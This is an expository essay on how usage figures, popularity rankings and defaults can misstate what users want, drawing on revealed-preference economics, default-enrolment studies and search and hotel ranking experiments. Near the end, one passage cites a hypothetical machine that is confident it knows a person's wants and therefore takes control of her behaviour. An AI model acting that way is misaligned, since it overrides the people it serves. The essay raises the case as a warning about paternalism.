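# Usage, Rankings and Defaults as Evidence of What Users Want

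## What usage, ranking and default data record

Usage data record what people did with a product, such as how many opened it, how often they came back, and what they clicked, watched or downloaded. Companies cite these records as proof that people like their products. Courts look at them when deciding whether a firm won its market by being better, and AI developers use them to rank and train models. All three infer a preference (what a person would choose between options) from a record of behaviour. The inference is often fair, but behaviour also depends on what was available to the person, what she happened to see and what was switched on by default.

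Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), an account of the company's May developer conference, reports that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with Google's search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly active users. A few weeks earlier, in Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that people love the company's AI features in search and come back to Search more. He also linked love for the product to use of it when he discussed AI Mode, the conversational version of Google search. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* opens with his remark that "People love it", which he followed immediately by citing its billion monthly users.

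Yet Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes the summaries as a core feature that users cannot turn off. Anyone who wants plain links can select a "Web" filter, but only after running the search. Tangermann (2026) was still complaining about this in November 2026, in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*. So the 2.5 billion figure reflects the reach of Google Search at least as much as any liking for summaries. Fortune (2026) also treated it as a sign of how widely Google can distribute new AI features through products people already use.

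A popularity ranking orders options by some count of use, as a newspaper's most-read list does. Promotion is anything a seller or platform does to make an option more noticeable without changing the option itself, such as stacking one brand of biscuits at the end of a supermarket aisle. A default is the option a person gets without choosing, such as the ringtone on a new phone. A person makes an active choice when no option is preselected and she must pick one.

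A gatekeeper decides which options reach users and how prominently. The supermarket's buyer is one on a small scale. *Market or Markets?* (Hu, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) reports that regulators in the US, the UK and Europe consider Google Search one on a large scale, on the assumption that Google dominates general web search, and that Google denies it. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt made the question measurable in *An engine not a camera*. They define a search engine's "performative power" as its ability to steer web traffic by rearranging results, and they built a browser extension that estimates it with small randomised experiments.

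### From availability to log

Five things have to happen before a choice turns up in a company's records. The option is available, someone shows it to the person, the person considers it, she picks it, and the company logs the pick. Written as probabilities, with the bar meaning "given that all the earlier steps happened":

P(in the record) = P(available) × P(shown | available) × P(considered | shown) × P(picked | considered) × P(logged | picked)

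Preference mainly affects which option people pick. The other factors can make the product of all the factors large or small regardless of what people like. This creates a selection effect, a gap between recorded choices and preferences that arises because some options, people or choices are more likely than others to be recorded.

Availability limits usage data most directly, because people can only use what is offered. In a town with one café, that café has the whole market, whatever people think of the coffee. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a synthesis of work on the programs that pick posts, films or products for each user, points out that a person may want something that isn't available. Clicks on the available items won't show what that person wants.

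Usage data also reflect exposure, which is whether a person saw the option at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, give the example of a jazz lover whose log contains no jazz because the service recommends only pop. They work at Meta and want to replace raw logs with synthetic data, so they have a reason to stress the flaws of logs, but the point doesn't depend on their judgment, since nobody can click on something they never saw. The probability that a user saw or examined an option is called its propensity, and statistical corrections for exposure depend on knowing it.

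People can see an option without considering it. The options a person thinks about form her consideration set, which can be tiny. At the end of 2005, American savers could in principle choose among 8,454 mutual funds. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) uses this figure to show how hard an ordinary savings decision is. It also cites a study of workplace retirement plans in which participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu. Some people seem to respond to a long menu by putting off the whole decision.

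Lists add position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, regardless of its merit. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the click rate for equally relevant items falls by more than half between first and fifth place. Position probably affects clicks in two ways, because some people never read down to the fifth item and others take a high place as a recommendation.

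Marketing can influence the choice itself. Funds that track the same share index are nearly interchangeable, yet their fees differ by a factor of about ten, and Beshears and colleagues attribute part of the willingness to pay the high fees to marketing. Defaults go further, because they can produce a recorded "choice" that nobody considered or made. Four American companies changed how new staff entered the retirement savings plan. Six months after hiring, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out. The share of employees who wanted a pension may have differed a little between the two groups, but hardly by 50 percentage points or more. At least one of the two enrolment rates must therefore be a poor measure of what the staff wanted, and the rates alone don't show which.

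The rule for what counts as a view can change a viewing figure by a third, even when viewers' tastes stay the same. Netflix used to count a household as having viewed a title once it had watched 70% of a film or of a single episode, then lowered the threshold to two minutes. Engadget's *Netflix changes how it counts viewing popularity, pumps up 'The Witcher'* (2020) reports that the nature series *Our Planet* had 33 million viewing households under the old rule and 45 million under the new one.

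MediaPost's *Netflix Adds 8.8M Subscribers In Q4, Intros New Viewership Reporting Method* reports Netflix's defence that two minutes is long enough to show an intentional choice and that the rule treats short and long titles alike. The second argument is reasonable, but the first is weaker. When Netflix ranked its most popular titles of the year by the two-minute measure, Fortune (2019) objected that the company promotes its own productions aggressively and autoplays many of them. An autoplayed title can run for two minutes before a viewer stops it.

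YouTube's threshold for counting a view is even lower for Shorts, its short videos. Since 31 March 2025, it has counted a view each time a Short starts to play or replay, with no minimum watching time. It keeps the older measure as "Engaged views".

Logs also leave things out. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a shopper buys a camera from one retailer and the accessories from another, so each firm records only part of what the shopper bought. A five-star rating can accompany a review that reads "Arrived broken, returning it".

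### Two assistants

A small invented example shows how far apart use and preference can drift even when every person chooses sensibly and every log is accurate.

Assistant A comes preinstalled on every phone, and everyone uses it. Assistant B costs nothing and is one download away, but only 30% of people ever try it. Of all people, 60% would prefer B after trying both. Trying is unrelated to taste, so the people who try B like it at the same rate as everybody else would. Each person then settles on whichever assistant she prefers among those she has tried. B's share of use is

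0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18%.

The other 82% use A, so its maker could truthfully claim in a press release that more than four in five people use it. That 82% consists of 12% who tried B and went back, 28% who never tried B and would still have stayed with A, and 42% who never tried B but would prefer it. Slightly more than half of A's users (42 out of 82) would therefore prefer B.

We cannot tell from B's 18% share alone how many people tried B or how many of them liked it. The share would be 18% if 30% of people tried B and 60% of those liked it, but also if 90% tried it and only 20% of those liked it. Collecting the same figure for ten more years would not distinguish the two cases. We would also need to know how many people tried B. If 30 out of every 100 people tried it and 18 stayed, then 60% of those who tried it stayed.

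Even that calculation assumes that trying B is unrelated to preferring it, which is rarely true because people tend to try what they expect to like. Suppose the 30% who try B are enthusiasts, 80% of whom prefer it, while the figure for the whole population remains 60%. B's share rises to 24%, and anyone who estimates the public's preference from the people who tried B will overstate it by 20 points.

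### Hidden and created preferences

In the example, A's placement hides a preference. People would choose B if they tried it, but they don't try it, so the log doesn't show this preference. Placement can also create a preference. People get used to where the buttons are and learn what to ask for and how, and after a year the familiar product really suits them better.

Arguments about defaults often confuse what people prefer today with which product was better when both were new. Suppose a year of using A, before anyone tries B, turns a third of the people who would have preferred B into people who prefer A. The proportion who prefer B after trying both then falls from 60% to 40%. If 30% of people try B, its share is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, and an accurate survey of people who have tried both finds that most prefer A. That survey correctly measures current preferences, but it isn't evidence that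 A was the better product when both were new.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) treats it as normal for a recommender to help form users' preferences, since users often know too little about the items on offer to have fully formed ones. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that a system built to predict what people will do can improve its score by making them more predictable. Popularity can similarly reinforce itself through a feedback loop, a process in which past choices determine what people see next, which shapes their later choices. A platform recommends popular items more, the recommendations bring clicks, and the clicks lead the platform to recommend those items again.

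Placement can even improve the product. Hovenkamp (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, studies the contracts under which Google pays browser and device makers to be the default search engine. In his model, search algorithms improve as they learn from use, so the default engine gets better because it has more users and therefore more data. Someone who later compares the engines and picks the default has good reason to, but the contract helped make that engine better.

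Lending B to users of A for a fortnight could help distinguish hidden preferences from created ones. Users who stay with B either already preferred it or came to prefer it during the trial. Those who go back to A may have preferred it all along or grown into it. Separating these explanations requires people with no history of using either, such as first-time phone owners, to try both. If these newcomers favour B while long-standing users of A go back to A, habit and learning are the likely reason.

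### Three things "want" can mean

So far, "prefer" has mostly meant preferring something after trying it. What people want can also be defined in other ways, and much disagreement over usage figures comes from people using different definitions.

A person's choice on the spot is what she picks given what she knows and her mood at the time. If she had a choice, clicks and views come closest to recording it.

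The choice people make after trying the alternatives matters most for an experience good, a product whose quality a person learns only by using it. Experience can greatly change how people use credit cards, for example. Beshears and colleagues report that new cardholders pay about five times as much in fees as cardholders with at least four years' experience, and that paying a fee cuts the chance of paying the same fee the next month by a third. Few people would interpret the early fees as a preference for paying late. Asking people to rate a product after they have used it helps, but according to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a rating can change with the wording of the question, the rater's mood and the time since they used the product.

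The choice a person endorses on reflection is the one she would stand by when she thinks about how she wants to live. It can conflict with choices she makes in full knowledge of the product. Smokers presumably know about cigarettes, yet in figures from 2002 that Beshears and colleagues quote, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but failed to quit.

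Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the same conflict with a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and must decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. With salad, the host could refill the bowl without worrying. Online platforms face the host's problem when they infer satisfaction from long sessions. In the paper's model, that inference works when a person's deliberate self controls every decision to stay, but it can fail when impulse makes some of those decisions. As a modelling decision, Kleinberg and colleagues count the deliberate self's wishes as the person's actual preferences. Someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos might object to this, although they grant that an appeal to impulse need not make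 anyone worse off.

People may also, on reflection, welcome a preference that a service has created in them. A person may use a music service because she hopes to acquire a taste for opera, and be glad if it gives her one. *Solutions to preference manipulation* calls such wishes about one's own preferences meta-preferences, and holds that without them nobody can tell welcome influence from manipulation.

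### The case for taking use seriously

Usage figures still have value, and the natural starting assumption is that they reflect what people want, because people can leave. If millions keep coming back to a product when a free rival is seconds away, the simplest explanation is that they get something out of it. A critic who rejects that explanation has to claim to know what those people want better than they do. Despite their warnings, Beshears and colleagues begin with a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. She knows both flavours and nobody has chosen for her, so her choice reveals a legitimate preference, and the shop should cater to it.

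Staying with a product is stronger evidence of what a person wants when leaving was easy and they knew the alternatives well. Economists have worked out formal conditions for this inference. Repeat use is generally stronger evidence than a first visit, and paying for a product is stronger evidence than using one that came with the phone. By this measure, Pichai's remark that people come back to Search more is better evidence than the 2.5 billion figure, because people can search elsewhere, but it concerns Search as a whole. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen studied the summaries themselves in a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. PPC Land reports that showing an AI Overview cut clicks to ordinary websites by 39.8% and did not improve how users experienced search.

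The argument from free exit is stronger for search engines. Google has long maintained that competition is "only a click away". In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) required Google users to make an active choice of search engine, and only 1.2% moved to Microsoft's Bing. Nearly all of them wanted Google, at least when asked to choose.

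## When a choice reveals a preference: the theory

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson formalized the inference from choices to preferences, an approach economists call revealed preference. If a person picks x when she could have had y, her choice reveals that she prefers x to y. An observer can infer this without asking her, just by knowing what she picked and what else was available.

The inference works only if people are consistent. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that someone who picks x from a menu containing y never picks y from a menu containing x. A person who takes tea from a menu of tea and coffee, but coffee from a menu of tea, coffee and juice, breaks this rule, and no fixed ranking of the three drinks can explain both choices. If someone's choices from every possible menu would obey the rule, a single ranking explains them all, and we can use it to predict what she would pick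 from a menu she has never faced. The ranking shows the order of her preferences but not how strong they are.

Usage data seldom allow even this test. The axiom concerns one person choosing from several menus, but a download log often shows many people each choosing once from much the same menu. Nobody can contradict herself with a single choice, so the absence of contradictions in such a log is not evidence that the choices reveal preferences.

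Amartya Sen, another economist, argued in the 1990s that sensible people break the weak axiom. A guest who finds one apple left in the bowl leaves it there, but if there are two she takes one. She has picked nothing over an apple from the first menu and an apple over nothing from the second. Her taste for apples is the same in both cases, but politeness keeps her from taking the last one. Menus can also carry information about the person offering them. Someone who would accept tea from a distant acquaintance may go home if he offers her a choice of tea and cocaine.

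One reply to Sen is to describe the options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "an apple" are different options. This preserves the axiom, but if an analyst may redescribe the options whenever a choice breaks it, no choice can count as evidence against it, and we can no longer use what a person picks from one menu to infer what she would want from another.

### The same menu under different defaults

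Defaults produce a different kind of reversal, in which the choice changes even though the menu stays the same. Economists call something a frame if it can affect what people choose but has no bearing on which option they would prefer to end up with. A default, the order of a list and the wording of a question can all be frames.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, adapt Samuelson's approach to choices that may depend on the frame, meaning how the options are presented. Roughly, they rank x above y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. By this criterion, an employee who joins the pension plan under either default ranks joining above not joining. The criterion doesn't rank the two options for an employee who keeps whichever default the employer sets.

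The resulting rankings are incomplete, but they are never circular. Suppose someone ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. If she were offered all three, x would rule out y, y would rule out z, and z would rule out x. She would have no option left, which is impossible because she has to choose something.

Analysts still have to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would keep its meaning if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. A car's colour would, so it is a feature of the car. They treat the moment at which the person chooses as a frame, because it describes the act of choosing and would lose its meaning if someone else chose. They accept that analysts will draw this line in different places.

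### Options that nobody noticed

Samuelson's definition also assumes that people consider everything on the menu. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, give the example of someone who reads only the first page of search results and picks the best item there. Her favourite may be on the second page, so we can't conclude that she prefers what she picked to everything the search engine found.

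If we know nothing about what people notice, their choices reveal nothing, since we could always claim that a person ignored everything except the option she took. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add one assumption. Write S for the menu and Γ(S) for a person's consideration set. Then

Γ(S) = Γ(S without y) whenever y is not in Γ(S).

Removing an option she had not noticed does not change the set of options she considers. They call a consideration set that behaves this way an attention filter.

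This modest assumption is enough to rank some options that a person did not choose. A traveller books hotel X from a list of X, Y and Z. Later Y is full, and she books Z. If she had not noticed Y the first time, its absence would have changed nothing and she would have booked X again. So she must have noticed Y, and since she still chose X, she prefers X to Y. We still don't know how she ranks X and Z, because she may have looked at X's part of town only because Y was there, and so missed X the second time.

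If removing Y doesn't change the traveller's choice, the traveller may have rejected Y or never seen it. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that the distinction matters to a firm with an unpopular product, because a product customers dislike and one they overlook need different remedies.

Many ways of narrowing a menu satisfy the assumption, such as considering only the three cheapest suppliers or the most heavily advertised brands. The assumption may fail when a shelf is crowded, because a shopper who overlooks a jar among forty others may spot it once the shop removes ten, even if she had not noticed those ten either.

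Limited attention can also make Bernheim and Rangel's criterion rank options wrongly. Take assistants A and B from the invented example in the previous section, and imagine a user who would prefer B but never looks for an alternative while A is on her phone. She never chooses B when A is available, so the criterion ranks A above B, the reverse of her preference. Masatlioglu and colleagues construct a case in which the choices themselves, interpreted using an attention filter, reveal the opposite of what the criterion implies. They report Bernheim and Rangel's reply that an analyst who knows a person believes she has fewer options than she does should take this into account. That is reasonable, but the analyst would need to know what she believed, which a usage log rarely records.

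Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti worked on related models, including one in which people first discard whole categories and then choose among what is left. In their model in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2014), each option has its own probability of coming to mind, and the person chooses the best of those that do. Suppose A always comes to a user's mind, B does so 30% of the time, and she prefers B. She will use B on 30% of occasions and A on 70%. If B is withdrawn, her use of A rises to 100%, but if A is withdrawn instead, her use of B stays at 30%, because she already chose B whenever she thought of it. This difference reveals that she prefers B, although she uses A more than twice as often.

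Recommendation services face a similar difficulty when they estimate tastes from clicks, because a person may pick a film that she likes or merely the least bad one on the screen. Analysts try to separate the two with statistical choice models, which treat the appeal of each option as a stable part plus random noise and assume that the person takes the option with the highest total. The result depends on the kind of noise the analyst assumes. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) gives an example in which two standard models both predict that a strong option would be chosen over a weak one 88.1% of the time. When a middling third option is added, both predict that it would be chosen 24.5% of the time, but one predicts 9.0% for the weak option and the other 5.3%. An analyst who uses the wrong model will misjudge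 how much people like the weak option.

Krause and Oosterhuis found that existing methods recovered preferences accurately only when the assumed model matched the way users really chose. Their own method learns the noise from the data and was more robust. They tested it on artificial data, where the true preferences are known, so the experiment provides little evidence about which model fits real people.

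### Comparing choices under two defaults

Default effects often make usage figures hard to interpret, but a change in the default can help uncover preferences. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show how to do this even if each person chooses only once.

Suppose 90% of people choose A when A is the default and 50% choose A when B is. Assume that a default only ever pulls people towards itself. Anyone who picks A while B is the default would then also pick A if it were the default, so 50% choose A either way. By the same reasoning, the 10% who pick B while A is the default choose B either way. The remaining 40% take whatever they are given. Of the 60% who choose consistently, 50 out of 60, or 83%, prefer A. In general, if a₁ is the share choosing A when A is the default and a₀ the share choosing A when B is, the proportion of consistent people who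 prefer A is

a₀ / (a₀ + 1 − a₁).

The other 40% may all prefer A, or none of them may, so the share of the whole population that prefers A can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. To narrow the range, we would need to know how people swayed by the default differ from the rest.

We can check the method on the two assistants, where we know the true answer. With A preinstalled, B's share was 18%. Had B been preinstalled, and had the same 30% of people tried the alternative, A's share would have been 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% and B's 88%. So 18% choose B either way and 12% choose A either way. Of these consistent people, 18 out of 30, or 60%, prefer B, which matches the true figure for the whole population. The method works here because whether people tried the alternative was unrelated to which assistant they preferred. If the people who try it are enthusiasts, 80% of whom prefer B, the formula gives 80%, which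 is correct only for the enthusiasts.

The calculation requires data collected under both defaults, so a company that has only ever shipped A can't do it from its own logs, however many users it has.

### Testing the assumptions on a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. The share of new employees who joined rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to join.

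These figures rest on four assumptions. The first is that the default does not change what people prefer, as it might if employees took automatic enrolment as advice from their employer. The new policy enrolled people at a contribution rate of 3% of salary. Employees not subject to it would probably have moved their own contributions to 3% if they had seen that rate as a recommendation, but they did not. This assumption would be harder to defend for software, where long use of a preinstalled product can create a preference for it.

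The people who face each default must also be comparable. Employees hired before and after the switch had similar observable characteristics, which supports this assumption without proving it.

The default must also push everyone the same way. But some people may distrust whatever their employer or phone maker has set up and reject it on principle. If a group contained enough of these contrarians, automatic enrolment would lower its participation. Goldin and Reck found no such group when they divided staff by pay, age, sex and race, though a few contrarians could still go undetected in groups where most people followed the default.

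Even a few contrarians can change the conclusion. In the 90% and 50% example, contrarians pick A when B is the default and B when A is, so the simple calculation wrongly counts them as consistent. Up to 10% of people could be contrarians. If 10% are, only 40% choose A either way and nobody chooses B either way. Without the same-direction assumption, the share of the population that prefers A could therefore be anything from 40% to 100%. Most people might prefer B, even though at least half choose A under each default.

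Finally, the method assumes that people who choose the same option under both defaults prefer it. This is the hardest assumption to test, because someone may make the same mistake under both. Among employees under 30 earning less than $20,000, the method suggests that most preferred to stay out of the plan. They may have been too focused on the present, or they may have expected to leave within two years, before the employer's contributions became theirs to keep. Goldin and Reck found that groups with a stronger estimated preference for joining were much more likely to be still at the firm after two years. This fits the second explanation, though it can't rule out some short-sightedness.

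Any estimate of how many employees wanted to join in total depends on what we assume about those the default swayed. Every row of the table except the first is based on the assumption that the default pushed everyone the same way.

| Assumption about the employees whom the default swayed | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| None, and contrarians may exist | 35.0% to 100% |
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
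| They want to join at most as often as consistent employees do | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| People override the default only when enough is at stake for them | 69.2% |

The 77.7% figure for the whole workforce is probably too high. Groups with more consistent employees also contained more people who wanted to join, and higher earners were more consistent and keener on the plan, so it is risky to treat people who resist a default as representative of everyone else. People who change a browser's default search engine, likewise, may well care more about search than most people do.

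Making a default easier to override would provide some evidence about what the people it sways want. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for a website that wants to use its customers' data. At first, 40% agree when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out. So 75% of customers are consistent, with 40% agreeing either way and 35% refusing either way. Then a change such as simpler privacy controls makes customers less sensitive to the default, and the figures become 45% and 50%. Now 95% are consistent, with 45% agreeing and 50% refusing. If the change hasn't altered what anyone wants, the additional 20% are made up of 5% who want to share their data and 15% who don't. So only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share, compared with just over half of those who were consistent from the start.

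### Telling a preference from a mistake

More data can't remove the need for an assumption about when people choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to work out the person's reward function, a score for how much she values each action in each situation, and her planner, the process that turns these values into behaviour, including all her biases and lapses. A pair fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces the behaviour the observer sees.

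Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour. A man who watches videos until two in the morning may love them and plan his evenings well. He may also hate them and always do the opposite of what he wants, or have no preferences and act on reflex. All three explanations predict the same evenings, so watching him for another year would not show which is true.

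Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account doesn't rule out the stranger ones either. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it. We can turn a sensible account of the man into its opposite by reversing the sign of his reward function and making his planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given. The two reversals cancel out and add almost nothing to the program's length. The accounts on which he wants exactly whatever he does, or wants nothing, are among the simplest.

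A realistic account is probably much longer, because it has to specify the size of each bias, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce that difference. Their proof also depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

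The solution is to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable decision. A common one is that people usually pick the better option and make mistakes at random. This works well for some tasks but fails when people repeat the same mistake, because the repeated mistake looks like a preference. Researchers can instead build a particular bias, such as short-sightedness, into the planner and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences.

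We could also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but his confident play suggests that his may be stronger, and she decides to call. She may want to win money and trust the odds given by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust his confidence. These opposite aims lead to the same decision. If we saw that her reasoning used only the cards, we would know that she wanted to win, but we would first have to be able to tell which parts of her reasoning referred to the cards.

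Nobody seriously thinks that the man with the videos hates them and is perfectly bad at avoiding them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and note that people often agree about what others want and where they act irrationally. They think people can agree because they share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. So the result gives no reason to take the absurd accounts seriously. But an analyst who infers preferences from usage relies on such an assumption and should be able to state it. Goldin and Reck, for example, assume that consistent choosers choose what they prefer.

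### When use rises and value falls

Unlike the absurd planners, which are easy to dismiss, a planner that sometimes fails to stop is familiar to most people. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose party host appeared in the previous section, model someone scrolling through posts or videos as such a planner. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so anything that goes wrong results from how it interprets their behaviour.

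The user has a deliberate self and an impulsive one. While her interest lasts, each item is worth v on average to her deliberate self, and after each item there is a probability q that she is still interested. Viewing an item costs W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. Once her interest has gone she would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, and then she moves on to the next without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average,

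items viewed per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit she wanted, and the second covers the part in which she couldn't stop. She knows this about herself and opens the app only if she expects the visit to be worth it overall.

Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and that the platform steadily makes its content more moreish without improving it.

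| Moreishness p | Items viewed per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| just over 0.83 | 0 (she stops coming) | 0 |

Use rises by 40% while value falls by 80%, and then the user suddenly quits. Suppose the platform had instead left p at 0 and improved the content so that her interest lasted 14 items on average. She would again view 14 items, but the visit would be worth 7. A platform that measured average session length would see 14 in both cases and could easily count both changes as successes. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, visits are longest at the level where they are worth nothing to the user.

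Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. In another version of the model, the value of each item rises with its moreishness. If it rises fast enough, use and value both increase at first, but later value falls while use keeps growing. So longer sessions may mean that users are better off on one platform but worse off on another, or even on the same platform a year later.

The model partly supports the argument that people can always leave. A user who keeps coming back must expect her visits to be worth something, or she would stay away. But we can't tell from this whether they are worth 7 or 1. The argument also assumes she knows how hard she finds it to stop. If she underestimates this, she may keep coming back to an app she would be better off without.

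### In defence of revealed preference

Critics of revealed preference also have to make assumptions, and these can be harder to check than the ones they reject. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, treat people's deliberate preferences as their true ones. Someone who decides at noon to be in bed by eleven, and at eleven decides to watch another episode, has made two conflicting choices. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one can defend either. The earlier decision was free of temptation, but perhaps people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel leave the two options unranked because choices alone can't settle the question.

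Some economists try to infer people's well-being from their choices using a theory about their mistakes, while others try to measure well-being directly. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim argues that both approaches have serious conceptual problems. He prefers to respect the choices themselves, without relying on claims about underlying aims that may be impossible to verify.

The other worry is paternalism. Bernheim and Rangel note that once an economist separates what people choose from what is good for them, she must either judge what is good for them herself or find another way to measure it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme version, in which a machine is confident that it knows what an imperfectly rational person wants. By its own measure, the machine always does better by taking control of the person's behaviour than by leaving her to act for herself. A platform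 that hides popular videos because it has decided that users don't really want them also substitutes its judgement for theirs, though this case is much milder.

I find this defence stronger as a warning than as a method.

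## Experiments on ranking and displayed popularity

In an ordinary list, better options tend to be ranked higher and to be more popular, so researchers can't separate the effects of quality, position and popularity using a usage log alone. Experiments isolate the effects of position and popularity by keeping the options the same and randomly changing only their order or the popularity figures beside them. If choices then change, the quality of the options can't be the reason. Researchers have done this with search results, hotels, songs and comments, and most recently with language models making the choices instead of people.

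### Swapping search results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, gave Cornell University students ten questions to answer with Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. An eye tracker recorded what they looked at. In the first phase, which produced usable recordings of 29 students, they looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Google may have put the better page first, so in a second phase, with 22 students, the researchers altered Google's results pages before the students saw them. Some students saw the normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. None of them suspected that the results had been altered. Separate judges then compared how promising the results looked.

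The table combines the normal and swapped pages. It counts the cases in which a student clicked only one of the top two results.

| Judges' view of the top two results | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

When the judges saw no difference between the two results, students still chose the first one five times as often as the second. Relevance also mattered. The second result got 6% of these single clicks when it was the worse of the two and 38% when it was the better, so most clicks went to the first result even when it was worse. The sample is small, and it comes from a handful of students who each contributed several pages, so I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

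Joachims and colleagues conclude that people trust Google to put the better result first. Their eye-tracking data also fit a simpler explanation, which is haste. In the first phase, students who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time. Most of the others probably took the first link that looked good enough without comparing the two, and clicks alone can't distinguish this from trust.

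Reversing the results allows a rough comparison of how much position and relevance affected clicks. In the normal order, the average click fell on position 2.66. With ten results reversed, the average would have stayed at 2.66 if students had ignored the content, and would have been 8.34 if they had clicked exactly the same pages as before. The actual average was 4.03, about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.34. Students also clicked less when the order was reversed, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80.

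A click that goes against the order is more informative. If a student skips the first two results and clicks the third, she has probably seen all three, and position bias can't explain her choice. Joachims and colleagues treated each such click as a preference for the clicked result over the skipped ones above it. In the first phase, these inferred preferences matched the judges' in 81% of cases, not far below the 90% agreement between judges. They matched about as often when the order was reversed. Goldin and Reck's method for defaults relies on a similar idea.

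### Hotels in random order

Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed a much larger experiment, in which people were spending their own money. Expedia, an online travel agent, showed some customers its usual list of hotels, with the most relevant at the top, and others a list in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches between November 2012 and June 2013, 31% of which returned hotels in random order.

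On the random lists, a hotel in the top five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than one below twentieth place, after adjustment for price, star rating and other features. That is a large difference, since the average hotel got a click only about 4.4% of the time. An extra star was associated with an increase of 1.6 points, so a place in the top five made nearly as much difference as four extra stars. The advantage fell to 2.7 points for places six to ten.

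Position made no detectable difference to whether people booked a hotel after clicking on it. In this sample, about 7% of clicks on the random lists led to a booking. The rate for the top five places was within 0.01 percentage points of the rate below twentieth place, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. So a high position seems to have increased a hotel's bookings only by getting more people to look at it. If moving up the list doubles a hotel's clicks, its bookings should roughly double too, and a chart of bookings will make it look twice as popular even though the people who look at it like it no more than before.

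On Expedia's usual lists, hotels near the top also turned more of their clicks into bookings. The random lists suggest that this was because Expedia had put better matches at the top, though an analyst with only the log of the usual lists might conclude that a high position persuades people to buy. Ursu also estimated the effect of position in money, at $2.64 on average, which the published version of *The Power of Rankings* lowers to $1.92. Earlier estimates, made without random lists, were as high as $35.

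The hotels were listed in random order, but users chose which ones to click. Someone who reaches the twenty-fifth hotel may be more determined to book than someone who clicks the first, so equal booking rates don't quite prove that position stops mattering after the click. Expedia also released only searches with at least one click and over-represented those that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that this doesn't distort comparisons between positions, but the results may not apply to people who saw a random list and left without clicking.

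The lists also help explain why people click near the top. Expedia usually reserves a few places, such as the fifth and the eleventh, for an advert offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. The advert pushes the next hotel down a place without changing its rank among the hotels. Ursu found that people clicked a hotel less when an advert had displaced it, and concluded that position matters because looking further takes effort, not because people expect higher hotels to be better. This differs from the trust explanation for Google, but people may have less need to trust the order of a hotel list because it shows prices, star ratings and review scores.

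### Running the same market eight times

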